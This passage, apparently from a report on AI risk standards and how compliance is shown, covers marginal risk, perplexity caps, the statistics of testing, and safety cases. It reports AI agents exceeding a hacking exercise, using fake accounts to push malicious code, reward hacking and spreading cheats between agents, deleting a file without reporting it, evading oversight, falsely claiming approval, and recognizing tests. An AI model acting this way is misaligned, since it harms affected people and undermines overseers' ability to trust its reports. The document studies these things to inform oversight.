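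For accidents, the argument is weaker still, because people who get harmful medical advice from one model usually would not have got it from another. It is weakest for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could raise the total chance of an escape to about 2%, and the two might also exchange code or strategies.

A company would need to know a good deal about its rival to apply the clause correctly. Even evaluating its own model can be hard. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards may be secret, and a company with money at stake may be quick to conclude that they are weak. Once one company relaxes its safeguards, others can cite it to justify relaxing theirs, so the least careful developer ends up setting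 the standard for everyone.

#### Risk that no developer counts

Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can leave out most of the danger when any of several developers could cause the same catastrophe. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of building a superhuman system. The first such system determines what happens to everyone, and it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 87.5%, so the total risk is 17.5%. If one developer withdrew, the chance of success would fall to 75% and the risk to 15%, so each developer's marginal risk is only 2.5 percentage points.

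Each developer can therefore truthfully claim to add only 2.5 percentage points. The three contributions total 7.5 points, and no developer counts the other ten, which would disappear only if all three stopped. A regulator who asked each developer about its marginal risk would hear three small numbers and might never consider a joint agreement, which would help most.

A developer might reply that it lowers the total risk by participating, because it is more careful than its rivals and might finish before them. That could well be true if the risk from its system were 5% instead of 20%. But the developer may also speed up the race or publish methods that others use, and a fair estimate of its marginal effect would have to count both.

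Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five operators liable for failing to protect the worker.

### Stating added risk as an absolute number

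Where AI makes an existing danger worse, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes, as the marginal approach does, since a developer isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. But they would state that increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill one, a 5% rise means 5,000 more deaths a year from heart attacks and one more every 20 years from sharks.

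Some risks have no baseline from before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, then calculates how much the models add to it. It notes that this works differently for loss of control over AI, which has no such baseline. If the risk before AI was zero, any multiple of it is also zero, so a relative standard would forbid every system with any such risk. A limit on added risk still makes sense, because the added risk is the whole risk.

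An absolute limit doesn't by itself stop the total risk from rising. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, 50 releases may add up to five points. To prevent this, the limit has to cover the combined risk that all developers have added since a fixed date. Koessler and colleagues leave open whether the starting point should include no current AI systems, all of them, or only those of competitors. They also warn against counting the systems that competitors are expected to release, because each company might then behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

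With a fixed starting date and a shared total, the limit on added risk becomes an absolute standard that excludes the risk people already faced. Comparing risk with the baseline still helps to decide what a developer is responsible for, but the permitted risk can no longer grow with each release.

### Human ability as a baseline

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than how much risk it poses, so that humanity keeps control of its own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't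 fall behind, but it hasn't proposed an inspector, a penalty or a number for the first limit.

A quantilizer can lose humans' ignorance of how to take over the world, but an agent held near human ability would keep more of it. However, this limit would not reduce exposure, because a developer could still run a million copies of an agent no more capable than a human clerk.

The baseline could also move. OpenAI's proposal would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. If human abilities include what people can do with AI tools, better AI raises the human baseline, which in turn permits better AI. The proposal would need to specify whether it means people with or without AI tools, much as a marginal risk standard must specify a pre-AI or post-AI baseline.

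OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other training methods mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki published the company's own scores to encourage a common standard, even though this gave competitors information.

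Perplexity can be used to compare models with each other, but it doesn't measure how capable they are relative to people. A model can predict the next word of a web page better than any person and still be worse than people at running a laboratory. Somebody would have to work out how much better than people a model with a given score is, and the answer could differ between kinds of work.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company by publishing its scores and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer that had reached the limit might therefore use more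 reinforcement learning to keep improving its models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress such a limit would miss. It compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap left developers with no other way to improve their models.

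A shift towards reinforcement learning would affect risk as well as speed. Cohen and colleagues found that agents in this stage of training amplified behaviour to which their base model had given only a small probability. A cap on perplexity could therefore hold the base model steady while developers trained agents to depart further from it.

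## Whether compliance with either standard can be shown

Once the DNA company's developer has chosen a baseline and a limit, a regulator may ask for proof that the agent stays within the limit. If the limit is 100 times the baseline probability, the developer can use the agent's logs, which record the probability of each action under both the agent and the base distribution. A short program can check that the first is never more than 100 times the second. This check doesn't require an estimate of the human risk *h*, but without that estimate the total risk remains unknown.

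An absolute limit of one in a million per year makes the allowed risk clear, but the developer must still show that the agent meets it. A year of logs isn't enough to show this, because an agent with a yearly risk of one in a hundred would probably also get through its first year without causing a catastrophe.

The logs are also weaker evidence about people than they seem, because the agent is compared only with a model of the clerks. Finding out how rarely real clerks do something takes the same kind of evidence as showing that an agent meets an absolute limit.

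### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its risk of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so an agent with a risk above about 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Statisticians therefore use about 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on *p*, which they call the "rule of three".

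The table applies the rule to an agent that makes ten million decisions a year, with an invented cost of one cent per trial.

| Risk per decision to be ruled out | Clean trials needed | Time for one agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.6 hours | $30 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.6 months | $30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300 years | $30 million |
| 1 in 10^15 | 3 × 10^15 | 300 million years | $30 trillion |

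A large developer could run the trials in the third row, and 1,000 copies of the agent working in a simulation would finish them in under four months. The last row shows the testing that Russell's looser yearly limit would require for this agent. At least in principle, the trials would have to start again after any update, because the old ones tested a different agent. A simulation also contains only the dangers that its designers put there, so even three billion clean trials would provide no evidence about a danger nobody thought of.

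Showing that an agent breaks a limit can take far fewer trials than showing that it complies. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of failure is one in a billion per trial. If that were true, a million trials would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, so a single failure would be strong evidence that the claim is wrong.

Showing that a system matches a human rate also takes a lot of testing. People in the United States die in road crashes at a rate of very roughly one per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, which would take 1,000 cars six years at 50,000 miles a year each. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and cars would need to be more than four times as safe to have an even chance.

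The road deaths do give the company a human rate to aim at. To show by testing that *p* is at most 100 times *h*, a developer needs an upper limit on *p* and a lower limit on *h*. If no clerk has ever caused a catastrophe, *h* could be zero, and no number of trials without a catastrophe can show that *p* is within 100 times *h*. For catastrophes of this kind, the developer has to build the multiple into the agent, as in a quantilizer.

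For a disaster without precedent, the human record gives only a doubtful upper limit on *h*. Roughly 100 billion people have lived and none has ended humanity, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about three in 100 billion lives. But if someone had ended humanity, nobody would be here to count, so we could only have observed a record with no such disaster. And if only 3,000 of those people ever had the means to kill everyone, the upper limit rises to one in 1,000 for each of them, and a standard set at 100 times that rate would permit a risk of 10%.

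### Why trials of AI agents are rarely independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Three billion runs of an agent might consist of 1,000 scenarios repeated three million times each. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials, and can conclude only that the agent fails in fewer than about three scenarios in 1,000.

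An agent that can recognize a test causes a worse problem, because it may behave well only in the tests it recognizes. Suppose it recognizes 99% of the three billion trials and would pass those however it behaves elsewhere. Then only the other 30 million trials count, and the upper limit rises from one in a billion to one in ten million. If it recognizes all of them, none count. The developer usually doesn't know how many trials the agent recognizes.

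A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to establish whether an AI agent meets either standard. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet connected and the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognized the test. The results fit both explanations, but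 the good behavior should carry over to real work if training is the reason and may not if the models recognized the test.

Agents also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

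A tester who ran such agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a group. The tester also could not count a network of 256 agents as 256 independent trials, because one agent cheating early can change what many of the others do.

### What measured misbehaviour can resolve

Ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents is common enough to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

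A gap that wide is real, and a company choosing an agent should take it seriously. Small differences near the bottom of the range mean less. If each of the 25 scenarios has a single variant that Gray Swan runs five times, there are 125 runs, and one run accounts for 0.8%. Even a perfect score over 125 independent runs would leave an upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate. Gray Swan's competitions, in which people try to break models' safeguards, are much larger, with 8.5 million conversations. If none of those conversations had broken a safeguard, the upper limit would still be about one in 2.8 million.

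The measured rate of cheating also depends on who measures it and how. The Decoder reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in UK AISI's own tests of hacking ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on another set of hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits used different models and denominators, which may explain part of the gap. Instructions also affected the rate. The strictest warning cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned.

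Asking the agent about its behavior does little to show compliance. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that they called it wrong in less than half of cases.

Records of real work avoid some of the problems of tests, since the agent has less reason to think it is being tested. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

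For rarer events, the estimated rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the cases. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four and nothing else as serious. The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the later scan gives one per 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, mainly because the later scan included many transcripts from other kinds of work.

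Converting these numbers into a risk of catastrophe requires knowing how often a severe lapse leads to disaster. At a 2% rate of severe lapses, the risk per session is one in 50 million if one severe lapse in a million leads to disaster, but one in 50 billion if only one in a billion does. Programming sessions provide no evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

A tester could, however, measure the risk multiple for cheating directly by giving human engineers the same 25 scenarios. If the engineers cheated in 2% of runs, the multiple would be 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 31 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A relative standard can therefore be tested at modest cost for common misbehaviour, though not for catastrophes.

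### What developers state and what reviewers conclude

Checking compliance also requires a stated limit, which the companies' policies lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through.

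The scores rate written policies, so a company can score well on detailed promises it breaks, or badly because its policy is vague even though its practices are careful. The policies have also changed since the study. Anthropic replaced the version that was scored in February 2026. The difficulties of working in a young field don't fully explain the low scores, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

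Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar complaint about five of these companies' earlier policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a MIRI series whose contributors speak for themselves. They object that the policies list foreseeable dangers and guard against each without estimating the total risk, including from dangers nobody has identified. They want developers to publish probabilities, even if these are guesses, largely so that others can dispute them. They also suspect that an honest estimate would be unacceptably high, which gives companies a reason not to produce one.

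The companies' policies contain some reasons for the omission, though not as replies to this criticism. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory. Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considers research on the likelihood of that risk immature. That is a poor reason to leave the risk out, since a developer with good reason to distrust a precise figure could publish a wide range instead.

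Anthropic has gone furthest towards an answer, by publishing assessments of the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

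METR's outside review of that assessment is the best evidence of what anyone can currently establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

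Reviewers with more access may be unable to publish the evidence they rely on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The motive is understandable, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most, and METR considered much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations.

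In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can therefore check that a company followed its procedure, but not that the procedure keeps the risk below a limit.

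### Arguments, estimates and stand-ins

Testing can't reach the necessary numbers, so developers rely on other kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument may be that the system can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment through eight claims and gives likelihoods in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

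An argument of this kind can cover dangers too rare to test for, and critics can challenge each step separately. But the steps are hard to combine. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unlikely things to happen. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% gets a probability of one in 8,000, while one who takes it to mean 25% gets one in 64. Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, but one weakness, such as the model's ability to recognize tests, could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists this ability among the limitations of its argument.

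The argument may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the risk is really one in 10,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million, 1,000 times the stated figure. To justify a claim of one in a billion, a developer must therefore be almost certain that the reasoning is sound, and nobody can yet be that certain about advanced AI.

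A regulator can compare experts' numerical estimates with a limit, but experts' track records can't confirm very small estimates. Showing that events an expert calls one in a million happen less often than one time in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent one-in-a-million forecasts, with none of the events occurring. Like tests, estimates are more useful for showing that a developer exceeds a limit, which is how Russell uses them, than for showing that it complies.

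A third option is to limit something observable as a proxy for risk. Capability is the usual choice, and METR relied mostly on it when agreeing that the risk from misalignment was low. If a model can't plan and carry out a takeover, there is no need to establish whether it would attempt one. But Collman and colleagues point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may get more out of it and the model may deliberately underperform. Capability limits also offer less reassurance as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

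Permissions are easier to check than capabilities. An engineer can confirm, without estimating any probability, that the DNA company's agent has no access to the screening rules. But the engineer can be mistaken about what the agent can reach. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the access restrictions as well as a description of them.

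Such tests could greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a strict limit. Suppose a dangerous order can ship only if the agent approves it and a separate lock fails. If each barrier fails about once in 32,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion times. By the rule of three, supporting each figure takes about 95,000 trials without a failure, or 190,000 in total, instead of three billion. But this works only if the failures are independent. A shared fault that defeated both barriers once in a million times would make the actual risk 1,000 times higher, and the separate tests would almost certainly miss it. To rule out such a fault by testing alone, the company would have to test both barriers together, which again takes three billion trials.
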